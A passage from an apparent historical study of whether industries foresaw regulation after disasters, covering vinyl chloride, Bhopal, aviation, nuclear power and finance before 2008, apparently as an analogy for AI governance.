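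The two historians disagree about what the producers expected. In an interview with PBS, Markowitz said the producers seemed to know the story would come out eventually and wanted to delay it for as long as possible. Rosner was not sure they had expected it to come out. If Markowitz is right, the producers foresaw the backlash and tried to postpone it.

### The vinyl chloride rules

In January 1974 Goodrich told NIOSH that workers from its plant in Louisville, Kentucky, had died of angiosarcoma. Creech, the doctor who had found the bone disease ten years earlier, had noticed the deaths. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) cut its workplace limit to 50 ppm that April, and then to 1 ppm from April 1975.

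The trade association said that a vinyl chloride limit below 50 ppm would be "simply a requirement for liquidation of a major industry" (Cry Wolf Project, *OSHA Vinyl Chloride Standard Quotes*). Soffritti and colleagues report industry estimates of up to $90 billion in costs and 2 million lost jobs. A later analysis put the actual cost at $278 million. Companies have reason to exaggerate in public, but Union Carbide had also argued in private that plants could not run at 5 ppm, so at least some of the fear was probably sincere.

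Under the formula in the previous section, such an inflated forecast should have made the producers more careful, but they mostly tried to delay the rule. They would have had less reason to hide the danger if they had known how cheaply they could control the gas.

### Bhopal

Union Carbide also majority-owned the company that ran a pesticide plant in Bhopal, in central India. The plant stored large quantities of methyl isocyanate, a highly toxic liquid that reacts violently with water. In May 1982 engineers from the parent company inspected the plant. They reported no imminent danger but warned that faulty equipment or poor maintenance could release toxic gas. They also criticised the upkeep of safety valves and instruments, the lack of fixed water sprays in some areas, and the high turnover of staff. The Indian subsidiary drew up a plan to address these points and later reported that it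 had dealt with most of them.

The audit contained a warning about an accident but nothing about what governments might do afterwards. Local officials gave the company little reason to worry about that. The Bhopal journalist Rajkumar Keswani published warnings about the plant in 1982, but the state's labour minister assured legislators that it was safe.

The plant was losing money, and its managers were cutting costs. In 1984 they shut down the refrigeration that kept the methyl isocyanate cool. On the night of 2 December, water entered a storage tank and set off a runaway reaction, which released about 40 tonnes of gas over the city. A flare meant to burn off escaping gas was out of service, and a device meant to neutralise it was overwhelmed. The state government eventually attributed 3,787 deaths to the leak, and other estimates are several times higher. The leak injured more than half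 a million people. Union Carbide has maintained that a disgruntled worker deliberately put the water into the tank. Many investigators and campaigners reject this explanation, and sabotage would not explain why so many of the safeguards were out of use.

In September 1984, after inspecting Union Carbide's American plant in Institute, West Virginia, the company's engineers also warned of a possible runaway reaction in its methyl isocyanate tanks. The company did not send the warning to Bhopal. After the Bhopal disaster it stopped making the chemical at Institute, spent several million dollars on safety improvements, and restarted production in May 1985. That August a cloud of a different chemical, aldicarb oxime, escaped from the plant and sent about 135 people to hospital. Nobody died, but the leak showed Americans that such accidents were not only a problem for poorer countries.

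In October 1986 Congress passed the Emergency Planning and Community Right-to-Know Act. It required local authorities to plan for chemical emergencies, and companies to report which hazardous chemicals they stored and the amounts of many toxic substances they released each year. It did not ban any chemicals or tell companies how to build their tanks. This was a fairly mild response for an industry that had just seen thousands of people die, though it made secrecy like that over vinyl chloride harder.

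Some firms reduced the danger before the law required anything. DuPont, for example, changed its process at a Texas plant to make methyl isocyanate as needed, so it no longer had to store large amounts. But DuPont was responding to Bhopal, so this is evidence of firms learning from a disaster, which is easier than anticipating one.

### Responsible Care

The chemical industry's voluntary safety code, Responsible Care, began in Canada, and its first draft predates the Bhopal disaster. The Canadian Chemical Producers' Association wrote a statement of principles in the late 1970s and invited its members to sign, but only some had done so by the time of the disaster. Afterwards the association made signing a condition of membership, so companies could no longer benefit from its reputation without committing to the principles.

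The American association adopted the code in 1988, almost four years after Bhopal and two years after the right-to-know law. It had also handled the vinyl chloride secrets, and was by then renamed the Chemical Manufacturers Association. In 1985 it had started a programme to help plants work with their neighbours to plan for emergencies.

Jean Bélanger, who led the Canadian association, and the executives who brought the Responsible Care code to the United States presented it mainly as an answer to public distrust. They feared that this distrust would lead to ever stricter laws and to towns refusing the industry's plants. Responsible Care is therefore a fairly clear case of pre-emptive self-regulation, and of companies trying to protect a shared reputation. The Canadian draft suggests that a few people had this worry before 1984, but most of the explanations date from after Bhopal, when it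 was easy to see what the industry should have feared.

Companies largely judged their own compliance with the early code, so outsiders could not easily check it. The statistical studies discussed later cover whether members cut their emissions and how Bhopal affected chemical companies' share prices.

### Warning, action and rule

| | Vinyl chloride | Bhopal |
|---|---|---|
| Early warning | 1959: Dow scientist tells Goodrich that the 500 ppm limit is unsafe | May 1982: audit warns of possible toxic releases |
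| Later warning | November 1972: American producers hear of tumours at 250 ppm | September 1984: engineers warn of a runaway reaction at Institute |
| Action before the disaster | 1973: producers leave the aerosol market and drop the 50 ppm proposal | 1982–84: subsidiary reports most faults corrected, then shuts off refrigeration |
| Disaster | January 1974: Goodrich reports the cancer deaths | December 1984: gas leak |
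| Main American rule | April 1974: 50 ppm; April 1975: 1 ppm | October 1986: right-to-know law |
| Voluntary code | None specific to the chemical | 1988: American association adopts Responsible Care |

The first three of the five links held for vinyl chloride. By early 1973 the producers knew that the gas caused cancer in animals at ordinary factory levels, but had no proof that it did so in people. They expected strict rules and thought those rules might close their plants. The fourth and fifth links held in the aerosol business, where leaving was cheap and the threat came mostly from lawsuits. The fifth failed in the factories, because influencing the regulator looked cheaper than cleaning the air.

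At Bhopal, only the engineers saw that a serious release was possible, and the managers kept running the plant with its safeguards out of use. Nothing in the 1982 audit suggests that anyone considered the rules a disaster might bring, and the state government had shown little interest in imposing any. The leaders of Responsible Care did expect disasters to lead to regulation, but most of their members came to that view only after Bhopal.

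## Company and inquiry records: aviation and nuclear power

Airline passengers and people who live near nuclear reactors cannot inspect the aircraft or the reactors themselves. Firms in each industry therefore share a reputation to an unusual degree, and their managers had better reason than most to think about what the public and the government would do after a disaster.

### The campaign for the Air Commerce Act

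After the First World War, the American government sold thousands of military aeroplanes cheaply. Barnstormers, pilots who toured the country performing stunts and selling rides, bought many of them. No federal agency licensed pilots or inspected aircraft, and crashes often killed passengers and spectators as well as pilots. By the mid-1920s many towns had banned flying circuses.

Companies that hoped to make money carrying mail and passengers wanted federal rules. In June 1921 more than fifty airline executives, manufacturers and pilots petitioned the president for federal leadership. That December Herbert Hoover, then Secretary of Commerce, wrote that aviation was the only industry that favoured its own federal regulation. Lee (1984), in *Herbert Hoover and the Development of Commercial Aviation, 1921–1926*, calls this famous remark hyperbole. Hoover was supplying a line for a congressman's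 speech, and certainly knew that other industries wanted regulation too.

The companies' reasons for wanting federal regulation were mostly commercial. Edward Warner, an aeronautical engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, explained them to a student newspaper in October 1922 on behalf of a new national association (The Harvard Crimson's *National Aeronautical Association Has Many Objects* (1922)). Airlines needed marked routes, landing fields and lights, and Warner thought expecting private companies to provide them was like asking a shipping line to maintain the lighthouses. He also wanted a national licence for pilots, because only some states licensed them. Executives worried that each state would write its own rules. Manufacturers hoped that federal certificates would drive out unsafe designs and persuade people to trust the rest. According to Downs, in *Calvin Coolidge,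 Dwight Morrow, and the Air Commerce Act of 1926*, the airlines also had no liability insurance.

Accidents mattered to these companies because the public did not distinguish between careful and careless fliers. The industry's trade body, the Aeronautical Chamber of Commerce, counted about 1,200 civilian aeroplanes in 1922, half of them operated by established companies. TIME's *Aeronautics* reported the Chamber's figures, in which the established companies had 12 accidents that injured seven people, while the "gypsy" pilots had 122 that injured a hundred. The Chamber had an interest in drawing this contrast, and its figures do not show how many hours each group flew, but these problems probably do not account for all of a tenfold difference between two fleets of the same size.

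A federal law, unlike a voluntary code, would bind the itinerant "gypsy" pilots. It would also cost the established companies little, since they already employed inspectors and experienced pilots. In the terms of the economic models, these companies were asking the government to end free-riding.

Hoover came closest to voicing a fear of regulatory backlash. In his notes for a meeting with manufacturers in July 1921, he wanted licences and inspections partly to keep civil aviation from "getting into bad repute" through stunt flying. The town bans on flying circuses show that local governments were willing to prohibit some kinds of flying. But the companies' usual complaint was that Congress ignored them. A 1923 editorial in Aviation Week observed that every organization directly concerned with aeronautics had called for federal rules, and that hardly anyone else cared. Companies that expected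 a harsh law after the next bad crash would have had little reason to complain of indifference.

Congress regulated aviation once the government's own mail was at risk. In February 1925 it authorised the Post Office to contract out its airmail routes to private airlines, which no one supervised. President Coolidge appointed a board under the banker Dwight Morrow to review aviation, and in May 1926 he signed the Air Commerce Act, which provided for licensed pilots, certified aircraft, marked airways and accident investigations.

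*The "Rock"* (Johnson, 2000) describes how the new Aeronautics Branch at first published detailed accident reports. After the industry objected, the branch published only statistics and gave some of its findings to the airlines privately. When a fatal crash occurred in January 1930, the airline's employees destroyed the wreckage overnight with a federal supervisor's permission. The supervisor explained, "We are trying to sell aviation to the public." The branch gave up its secrecy only after a crash in March 1931 killed Knute Rockne, the country's most famous football coach. By then sales had slumped, and TIME reported that manufacturers were asking for looser rules on flight instruction and medical examinations.

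Concern for public confidence explains both the request for rules and the secrecy, since the rules reassured customers and the accident reports alarmed them. The companies did adjust in advance, in a sense, because they asked for constraints on their own business before any great disaster, and the Act probably made flying safer. But they did so because customers were already staying away, which they could see without forecasting a future ban.

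### Sharing near misses after TWA 514

On 1 December 1974 a Trans World Airlines jet approaching Dulles Airport, near Washington, descended too early in cloud and hit a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board. Investigators traced the mistake to a chart that did not show minimum altitudes clearly and to confusion over what controllers meant when they cleared a flight to approach.

Six weeks earlier a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake in the same place and narrowly missed the ground. United had recently begun to let its crews report safety problems anonymously, and these pilots did. According to NASA's *ASRS Celebrates Its 20th Birthday* (1996), United warned its other pilots about the chart and notified the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the industry's regulator. The warning did not reach the TWA crew, because airlines had no established way to share such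 news.

United was careful, and there is no sign that it was hiding anything. It had protected its own passengers, but a crash by any airline using the same chart could still damage its reputation. A company that understood this would have had a selfish reason to warn its rivals. Good intentions were evidently not enough without a system for sharing such warnings.

In May 1975 the FAA announced a confidential reporting programme for the whole industry. Pilots were unlikely to report their mistakes to an agency that could take away their licences, so NASA collected the reports and removed the names, and the FAA, which paid for the programme, offered reporters some immunity from penalties. The programme, called the Aviation Safety Reporting System, opened in April 1976. In its first twenty years it handled more than 338,000 reports and issued over 2,500 alerts without breaching any reporter's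 confidentiality. *Legacy of TWA Flight 514* (2025), by the American pilots' union ALPA, recounts that the crash also led the FAA to make airlines install devices that warn pilots when they are approaching the ground.

Historians of aviation and nuclear power have a large record of disasters that nearly happened, which most other industries lack. The reports describe what pilots and controllers saw but contain very little about what executives feared Congress would do.

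### The 737 MAX

Boeing launched the 737 MAX in 2011 to compete with Airbus's new fuel-saving A320neo. The MAX's larger engines changed how it handled, so Boeing added software called MCAS that could push the nose down without a command from the pilots. The software relied on one sensor at a time. In October 2018 a faulty reading set it off on a Lion Air flight in Indonesia, and the crash killed 189 people. In March 2019 the same thing happened on an Ethiopian Airlines flight, and that crash killed 157.

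Democratic staff on the House Transportation Committee investigated for 18 months and published their conclusions in *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020). The committee's Republicans did not endorse them, though other inquiries reached similar findings about the aircraft. JURIST's *House committee finds failings at Boeing and FAA in 737 MAX probe* (2020) summarises the report's five themes, which include production pressure, a culture of concealment and Boeing's influence over its regulator.

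Much of the pressure concerned training. Airlines did not want to put pilots who already flew the older 737 through expensive simulator sessions, and Boeing had agreed to cut the price of each MAX it sold to Southwest Airlines by $1 million if the FAA required them. At a meeting in 2013, Boeing staff noted that describing MCAS as a new function might lead the FAA to ask for more certification work and more training. Boeing later obtained the FAA's permission to remove MCAS from the pilots' manual. Roll Call's *House committee* (2020) connects that request to the effort to avoid extra training, and reports that managers hung countdown clocks to remind staff of their deadlines.

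Boeing's staff also raised concerns about the aircraft itself. In a simulator in 2012, a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond to an unexpected MCAS activation and judged that the result would have been catastrophic. Boeing's safety analysis assumed that pilots would react in about four seconds. The company changed neither the design nor the training in response, according to Aviation Week's *Boeing Aware Of Pilot-Response Issues During MAX Certification, Report Finds*. In 2015 an engineer asked whether MCAS was vulnerable to the failure of a single sensor. In June 2018 Ed Pierson, a senior manager at the factory, urged Boeing to halt production because exhausted workers were making mistakes. The committee concluded that Boeing mishandled or dismissed internal safety concerns about MCAS, according to AirInsight (2020).

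These papers contain many examples of firms anticipating regulation. Boeing's staff foresaw a training requirement and worked for years to avoid it, in ways that made the aircraft more dangerous. But they do not seem to have foreseen a grounding. The best-known warnings from before the first crash concern faults in the aircraft, overwork in the factory and the cost of training, and none mentions that governments might stop the fleet from flying. This omission is less strange than it looks in hindsight, because the warnings came mostly from engineers and pilots whose job was to find faults. Their managers had less excuse, because in January 2013, while Boeing was designing the MAX, the FAA grounded another Boeing airliner, the 787, for three months after batteries overheated, even though nobody had died.

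Boeing stood to lose $150 million on Southwest's first order of 150 aircraft if the FAA required simulator training, but it later put the cost of the MAX grounding at more than $18 billion. If its managers had thought that skipping simulator training raised the chance of such a grounding by one percentage point, their expected loss would have been over $180 million, more than the $150 million at stake with Southwest. The comparison is incomplete, because requiring simulator training might also have cost Boeing sales to other airlines. But it suggests that Boeing's managers put the extra risk close to zero, or did not think about it at all.

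In November 2018, after the Lion Air crash, the American Airlines pilots' union met Boeing executives and pressed for emergency measures that would probably have grounded the MAX. The executives resisted, as they did not want to rush a software fix and expected pilots who now knew about MCAS to handle a malfunction. The following month the FAA estimated that, without a fix, the fleet might suffer about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime, but it still let the aircraft fly.

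Boeing's directors appear not to have discussed a grounding after the first crash. David Calhoun, the lead director and later chief executive, told a newspaper in 2019 that they had considered one. In 2021 a Delaware judge, who had seen some of the board's papers through a shareholders' complaint, wrote that this was false. The judge was deciding only whether the shareholders' lawsuit against the directors could go ahead. He allowed it, but the directors settled before a trial could test the evidence.

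China grounded the MAX on 11 March 2019, the day after the second crash. Most other countries followed, including the United States on 13 March. The American ban lasted twenty months and covered only the MAX, so Airbus lost nothing by it. According to models in which firms fear a ban, they should take the most care when the penalty falls only on the firm at fault. Boeing faced this kind of penalty, and regulators had recently grounded another of its aircraft, but it neglected the danger because its managers believed the MAX was safe.

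### Davis-Besse and Three Mile Island

On 24 September 1977 a relief valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio, and cooling water began to escape from the reactor. Misleading instruments led the operators to think the reactor held too much water, so they cut back the emergency pumps. After about twenty minutes they noticed the open valve and closed off the leak. The reactor was running at only 9 percent of full power, and the mistake did no damage.

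Joseph Kelly, an engineer at Babcock & Wilcox, which had designed the Davis-Besse reactor, wrote a memo about the danger in November 1977. In February 1978 a more senior engineer, Bert Dunn, warned that the same sequence at full power could well have uncovered the core and damaged the fuel. Dunn wanted the company to tell every utility with one of its reactors not to shut off the pumps so early, but other engineers worried that leaving them on would cause a different problem. The question passed between offices, and the company sent out no new instructions. James Creswell, an inspector at the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), was also worried about Davis-Besse, and he finally got a meeting with two of the agency's commissioners on 22 March 1979.

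Six days later the same kind of valve stuck open in another Babcock & Wilcox reactor, this one running at nearly full power, at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. The operators cut back the emergency cooling pumps, and more than two hours passed before anyone closed off the leak. About half the core melted. The containment building held almost all the radioactive material, but the accident frightened the country, and well over a hundred thousand people left the area.

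The plant's owner filed a $4 billion claim against the NRC for failing to pass on news of Davis-Besse, and the NRC replied that it did not vouch for the industry's designs (Devanney, in *TMI Lessons*). The claim was self-serving, because Babcock & Wilcox and the utilities could have shared the news themselves. But the owner was right that the news had not been passed on, and the same failure had kept United's warning from TWA. Unlike the vinyl chloride producers, Babcock & Wilcox does not seem to have kept quiet for fear of what a regulator would do. Its staff failed to settle a technical question that nobody in charge thought urgent.

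President Carter appointed a commission under John Kemeny, a mathematician and the president of Dartmouth College, to investigate the accident at Three Mile Island. In its report (President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island, 1979), the commission found that years of operation without any known harm to the public had turned a belief that the plants were safe enough into a conviction. Under *Attitudes and Practices*, it concluded that the fundamental problems lay with people, although popular discussion focused on equipment. It recommended strict federal standards but did not expect them to be enough, and wrote that the industry "must also set and police its own standards of excellence".

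In 1957 the companies that would build and run reactors persuaded Congress to cap their liability for an accident, since insurers would cover only a small part of the possible damage. In 1976 California barred new reactors until the federal government approved a way to dispose of their waste. So the industry knew that an accident could ruin a company and that a legislature could stop construction. Its managers do not seem to have considered what a legislature would do after an accident, and the utilities made no joint effort to raise the standards of the worst operators.

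### The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations

The nuclear industry opened the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in Atlanta in December 1979, within months of the Three Mile Island accident. Its head was Eugene Wilkinson, a retired admiral who had commanded the first nuclear submarine. Every utility with a reactor joined.

About every two years, INPO sent a team of its own staff and experienced people from other utilities to each plant for two weeks. They watched operators, reviewed maintenance records, and graded the plant from 1 (best) to 5. INPO kept the grades from the public so that plant staff would speak frankly, but it shared them with the utilities' chief executives at an annual meeting. An executive whose plant had a bad grade had to face colleagues whose own businesses that plant endangered.

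The utilities also insured their plants through a mutual company they owned, which required them to belong to INPO and charged less for plants with good grades. Shavell's remedy of compulsory insurance works in much the same way. INPO also had the backing of the NRC, which could close a plant. In 1987 the NRC shut down Peach Bottom in Pennsylvania because operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO then told the owner's directors that their management had failed, and the company's president and chief executive both left within months.

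In *Hostages of Each Other*, a close study of INPO and its industry, Rees (1994) attributes INPO's success, where so many voluntary codes fail, to the utilities' dependence on one another. After Three Mile Island, each utility understood that an accident at any plant could close its own, so it had a direct interest in how the others behaved. Even an accident abroad can close plants, as in 2011, when the German government closed eight reactors after the disaster at Fukushima in Japan. The utilities also had advantages that most industries lack. There were only a few dozen of them, and each sold electricity in its own territory, so lending an expert to another company did not help a competitor.

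American reactors became more reliable under this regime. In 1980 the average reactor shut itself down automatically about seven times a year, and by 2000 it did so less than once. INPO was not the only cause, because the NRC tightened its own rules in the same years. Devanney, an engineer and a critic of nuclear regulation, complains that the big utilities control INPO and that it pursues safety regardless of cost, so that a plant's dues are about as high as its liability premium. For deterrence, this spending counts in INPO's favour, because firms that feared an accident only a little would not pay so much to prevent one elsewhere.

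The peer inspection system has also failed, at Davis-Besse. In 2001 the NRC wanted the plant to shut down by the end of the year so that inspectors could look for cracks in the top of the reactor vessel. The owner persuaded the NRC to wait until February. In March 2002 workers found that leaking acid had eaten a hole the size of a football into the vessel's steel lid, and that a lining less than a centimetre thick was holding back the pressure. Despite 22 years of peer inspection, the utility had put every operator's licence at risk to avoid shutting down a few weeks earlier.

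Aviation and nuclear companies knew about the same kind of threat but acted on it at very different times. Airlines in the 1920s lost customers to fear every week, so they could see what unsafe flying cost them before Congress had done anything. Nuclear utilities had a spotless public record until 1979, and people living near a reactor could not take their business elsewhere, so the threat remained hypothetical. The near miss at Davis-Besse might have made it real, but the public barely heard of it, and the few engineers who understood it saw it as a problem with pumps. Three Mile Island was about as good a warning as an industry can hope for, since it destroyed one company's reactor and did little physical harm to anyone else, but the utilities did not act together until it happened.

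### Did the accident stop American reactor building?

The record of reactor orders does not support the simple claim that Three Mile Island put an end to new reactors. That claim is part of the case for deterrence. lc's forecast about AI research rested on it, and an executive who believes it has a vivid idea of what one accident can do.

American utilities' reactor orders peaked in 1973. Then the oil crisis and high inflation slowed the growth in demand for electricity and made it expensive to borrow for a plant that took ten years to build. By the end of September 1974, utilities had postponed 70 reactors and cancelled nine (American Nuclear Society's *Nuclear Plant Construction Delay and Cost 6*). In 1975 and 1976 they cancelled nine more reactors than they ordered, and in 1977 they cancelled another eight. They eventually gave up every reactor they had ordered after 1973. Most of this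 decline, and all of its early causes, came before the Three Mile Island accident in 1979.

The Three Mile Island accident made the nuclear industry's troubles worse. Walker, the NRC's own historian, calls it the most important event in the history of American nuclear regulation in *Three Mile Island* (2004). The NRC issued no new operating licences for almost a year, then imposed a long list of new requirements for control rooms, training and emergency plans. Owners of half-built plants had to redesign them while interest rates were at record levels. Power Magazine's *The Big Picture* counts 100 units delayed or cancelled by 1983, nearly 45 percent of the capacity that utilities had ordered, and attributes this to both the earlier financial troubles and the reaction to the accident.

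The reaction was most severe at Shoreham, a plant on Long Island. The NRC now required a plan for evacuating the surrounding area, and the county and state governments refused to take part in one. No federal law banned the plant, but it could not run without their cooperation. In 1989 the owner, which had spent over $5 billion on the finished reactor, agreed to hand it to the state for one dollar.

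Most owners did better. Utilities put about fifty more reactors into service after the Three Mile Island accident, and the United States ended the 1980s with far more nuclear power than it had at the start. Orders might have recovered in the 1980s without the accident, but low demand and high interest rates would have discouraged them in any case.

Hardly anyone wanted to order a reactor in 1979, so utilities would have had little to fear from a halt to new reactors alone. But they also stood to lose the right to run the plants they had already paid for, which were the plants INPO inspected.

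## Company, inquiry and trading records: finance before 2008

People in finance bet money on what they expect, so researchers can check their trades as well as what they wrote. If bankers foresaw the crash of 2007–08, or the strict rules that followed it, their trades, lobbying or testimony should show some sign of it.

### The derivatives agreement of 1995

Wall Street once acted on a fear that derivatives would be regulated, thirteen years before the crash. Derivatives are contracts whose value depends on something else, such as an interest rate or a share index. Some trade on exchanges under federal supervision. Banks and securities firms sell others privately to individual customers, in the over-the-counter market. In 1993 the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which supervises the exchanges, exempted many of these private contracts from its rules.

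In 1994 the consumer-goods company Procter & Gamble lost more than $150 million on contracts it had bought from Bankers Trust, and Orange County, California, went bankrupt after heavy losses of its own. In February 1995 the British bank Barings collapsed after losing about $1 billion on Japanese share futures. Congress, which had recently spent $150 billion rescuing savings banks, held hearings and considered legislation.

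On 9 March 1995 six securities firms (Goldman Sachs, Morgan Stanley, CS First Boston, Merrill Lynch, Salomon Brothers and Lehman Brothers) announced that they would police themselves. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Derivatives Sellers Agree to Police Themselves* (1995), each firm promised to report its 20 largest derivatives deals to federal regulators every quarter. It would identify customers by code number, and regulators could ask it to reveal who they were. Each firm would use its own computer model to estimate how much it could lose if markets swung sharply, and an outside auditor would check that it followed the new procedures. The firms also promised to explain the risks to their customers more clearly.

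The Los Angeles Times and the Wall Street Journal reported that the firms wanted to head off action by Congress. Lyon and Maxwell (2004), in *Preempting future regulations*, open their chapter on pre-emptive self-regulation with the Journal's sentence. The firms had offered regulators a voluntary framework in April 1994, before Orange County or Barings failed, so they were not simply reacting to those failures.

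Congress passed no derivatives law after the losses of 1994. One congressman had introduced a bill, H.R. 20, in early 1995, and later told a U.S. House of Representatives hearing that the industry and its regulators had put the bill's main provisions into effect on their own. But the voluntary agreement may not be the reason no law passed. The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, which Congress set up in 2009 to investigate the crash, attributed the failure of derivatives bills to intense lobbying by the dealers and to the opposition of Alan Greenspan, the chairman of the Federal Reserve.

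The six firms foresaw regulation and changed their conduct because of it, but they probably did little to make a crisis less likely. The agreement gave regulators more information, but it did not limit the risk a firm could take or set how much money it had to hold against losses. The firms' reports also relied on their own models, and models of that kind had failed as recently as February 1994, when interest rates jumped. Arthur Levitt, the chairman of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), preferred self-regulation partly because he "would not know precisely what to ask for" in a law.

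### The market by 2008

In May 1998 Brooksley Born, then head of the CFTC, asked for comments on whether the private derivatives market needed more regulation. On the same day Greenspan, Levitt and the Treasury secretary, Robert Rubin, publicly denounced the idea, and they proposed that Congress stop the CFTC from acting. That September the hedge fund Long-Term Capital Management nearly defaulted. *Deregulation* (Born 2011) recounts that the fund held derivatives with a face value of $1.25 trillion on less than $5 billion of its own money. The Federal Reserve Bank of New York feared for the whole financial system and persuaded fourteen of the fund's trading partners to rescue it.

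A few weeks later Congress passed the moratorium on the CFTC. The large banks and securities firms again wrote their own standards, and in 1999 they told a U.S. House of Representatives subcommittee that their report exceeded their own objective. In December 2000 Congress removed nearly all federal oversight of the private market.

The market then grew more than sevenfold, to a face value of $672.6 trillion in June 2008. Face value, the sum on which the two sides calculate their payments, exaggerates the money at stake. The contracts themselves were worth about $20 trillion. Credit default swaps, in which one side promises to pay the other if a borrower defaults, had barely existed in 1995. They were a small part of the market but did much of the damage. The insurer AIG sold $79 billion of them on risky mortgage securities without setting money aside for losses, and the government committed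 more than $180 billion to rescue it.

AIG was not one of the six firms, but most of them did badly too. Lehman Brothers went bankrupt in September 2008, and Merrill Lynch sold itself to Bank of America the same day. Salomon Brothers was by then part of Citigroup, which needed several rounds of government help. Goldman Sachs and Morgan Stanley each took $10 billion of public money. Only Credit Suisse, the Swiss bank that owned CS First Boston, got through without state capital.

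A banker in 2005 would have learned from this history not to worry much about new rules. Several big losses had led to a voluntary code, and after a near miss that threatened the whole system, Congress had restrained the regulator. Congress had also passed a strict accounting law in 2002, after frauds at Enron and WorldCom, but the banker still had evidence that the industry could handle Washington.

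### What executives told the inquiry

The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission interviewed more than 700 witnesses and reviewed millions of pages of documents. It concluded that the crisis was avoidable and that the leaders of finance and its regulators had ignored warnings. The six Democratic appointees, including Born, approved the report, and the four Republican appointees dissented. Three of the dissenters argued that American deregulation could not be the main cause, because European countries with different rules had suffered similar bubbles and bank failures. In the report, Born was also describing a dispute that she had lost in 1998, though few people now defend the side that won.

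Some employees saw trouble, but top executives described no such concern. In 2006 Richard Bowen, a senior manager at Citigroup, found that about 60 percent of the mortgages his division was buying fell short of the bank's own standards, and he repeatedly warned his superiors. Citigroup's former chief executive, Charles Prince, told the commission that $40 billion of highly rated mortgage securities would "not in any way have excited my attention". AIG's senior managers did not know the terms of the company's swaps. In August 2007 Joseph Cassano, who helped sell them, told investors it was hard to "see a scenario within any kind of realm of reason" in which AIG lost a dollar on those deals.

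These people had a reason to claim ignorance in 2010, since admitting foresight would have made them look reckless or fraudulent. But Cassano was speaking before the crash, to investors who would hold him to what he said.

The commission also criticised the belief, common among regulators before the crash, that an instinct for self-preservation would keep large financial firms from taking fatal risks. Greenspan had argued in 1997 that the self-interest of people in the market "generates private market regulation". In October 2008 he told Congress of his "shocked disbelief" that lenders' self-interest had failed to protect their shareholders. The deterrence claim assumes that firms fear what a government would do after a collapse, which is a stronger assumption than Greenspan's that they fear the collapse itself.

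Prince may have wanted a rule before the crash. Henry Paulson, then Treasury secretary, recalled in his memoirs that at a dinner in June 2007 Prince asked whether the government could order the banks not to take such risks, because competition made it hard for any of them to stop. Citigroup went on taking the risks. If Paulson remembered this correctly, Prince resembled the AI executive in Russell's story, who saw regulation as a rescue.

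The industry as a whole was working against safety rules. In the decade before the crisis it spent $2.7 billion on federal lobbying, and people and committees linked to it gave more than $1 billion to election campaigns. These totals cover everything banks wanted from Washington, including changes to tax and bankruptcy law, so they overstate the effort against safety rules. Rubin told the commission that he had privately agreed with Born about derivatives, but that the industry's opposition was too strong to overcome. This account is convenient for him, because he had signed the public statement against her, but it also fits the outcome.

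### Bankers' own homes

Cheng, Raina and Xiong (2014), in *Wall Street and the Housing Bubble*, looked for better evidence than testimony given after the crash. They studied middle managers in securitisation, the business of bundling mortgages and selling investors a share of the repayments. These managers priced mortgage securities, and their homes were a large part of their wealth. If they knew house prices were about to crash, they had strong reason to sell their homes, or at least not to buy more.

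The researchers chose 400 managers from the list of 1,760 people registered for the industry's main conference in early 2006 and traced their property records from 2000 to 2010. For comparison, they also traced the records of 400 analysts who covered large companies other than housebuilders, and 400 lawyers who did not specialise in property. The analysts worked for similar firms and also earned more in the boom, so comparing them with the managers helps to separate the effect of the managers' beliefs about housing from the effect of large bonuses.

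| Transactions per 100 homeowners | Securitisation managers | Share analysts | Lawyers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Homes sold and not replaced, 2004 | 4.0 | 5.0 | 3.4 |
| Homes sold and not replaced, 2005 | 2.4 | 4.4 | 6.0 |
| Homes sold and not replaced, 2006 | 3.0 | 4.0 | 1.9 |
| Second or more expensive homes bought, 2004 | 9.7 | 8.1 | 5.4 |
| Second or more expensive homes bought, 2005 | 12.1 | 7.0 | 8.2 |
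| Second or more expensive homes bought, 2006 | 7.3 | 6.5 | 6.2 |

The managers did not sell early, and in 2005, close to the peak, they bought considerably more than the analysts. The gap was widest in Southern California, where the bubble was larger than in New York, but that comparison included only 52 people. Over the whole decade, the managers' homes performed significantly worse as investments than those of either comparison group. Managers at firms whose shares later fell heavily did particularly badly.

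Cheng and colleagues could not see whether any of the managers had bet against housing in other ways, such as by short-selling housebuilders' shares. They also did not measure the managers' views on subprime mortgages, the loans to risky borrowers that failed first. A manager could have known that those loans were bad and still believed that prices in Greenwich or Santa Monica would hold. And they studied middle managers, who did not set their firms' policies. Still, the study is hard to reconcile with the popular view that Wall Street knew the crash was coming and sold its bad investments to everyone else. Some people at some firms did that, but the 400 managers in this study were, on average, buying second homes.

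### Bank shares during credit booms

A single crash might be a fluke, but Baron and Xiong (2017), in *Credit Expansion and Neglected Crash Risk*, studied 20 developed economies between 1920 and 2012. To test whether bank shareholders had anticipated trouble, they measured how fast bank lending had grown relative to the economy over the previous three years, then tracked bank share prices.

The test relies on how share prices respond to perceived risk. If investors see that a lending boom has made a crash more likely, they immediately pay less for bank shares, and anyone who buys at the lower price earns more on average as a reward for bearing the risk. If investors don't see the danger, they pay too much and earn less.

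Baron and Xiong found that fast lending growth made a crash in bank shares more likely, and that a rise of one standard deviation in that growth predicted returns 11.4 percentage points lower over the next three years. After the most extreme 5 percent of booms, bank shares returned 37.3 percent less than a safe investment over three years. A taste for risk can explain why investors accept a low return, but hardly why they would accept an expected loss on shares they could sell at any time. The results were similar for 1950 to 2003, which excludes both the Great Depression and the crash of 2008.

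The fall in a bank's shares after a crisis includes what investors expect new rules to cost. Shareholders who had foreseen the crash but ignored the prospect of new rules would have been partly right about the price. On average they were so wrong that they probably foresaw neither. A bank's managers are not its shareholders, but shareholders were supposed to press managers to be careful, and during a boom they saw no reason to.

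### Banks that did badly in 1998

After Russia defaulted on its debt in August 1998, bank shares fell by about a quarter on average before they recovered, a near miss that gave banks a chance to learn. *This Time Is the Same* (Fahlenbrach, Prilmeier and Stulz, 2011 working paper, published in the Journal of Finance in 2012) compares how 347 American banks performed in 1998 and in the crash ten years later, to test whether the banks that suffered most in 1998 became more careful.

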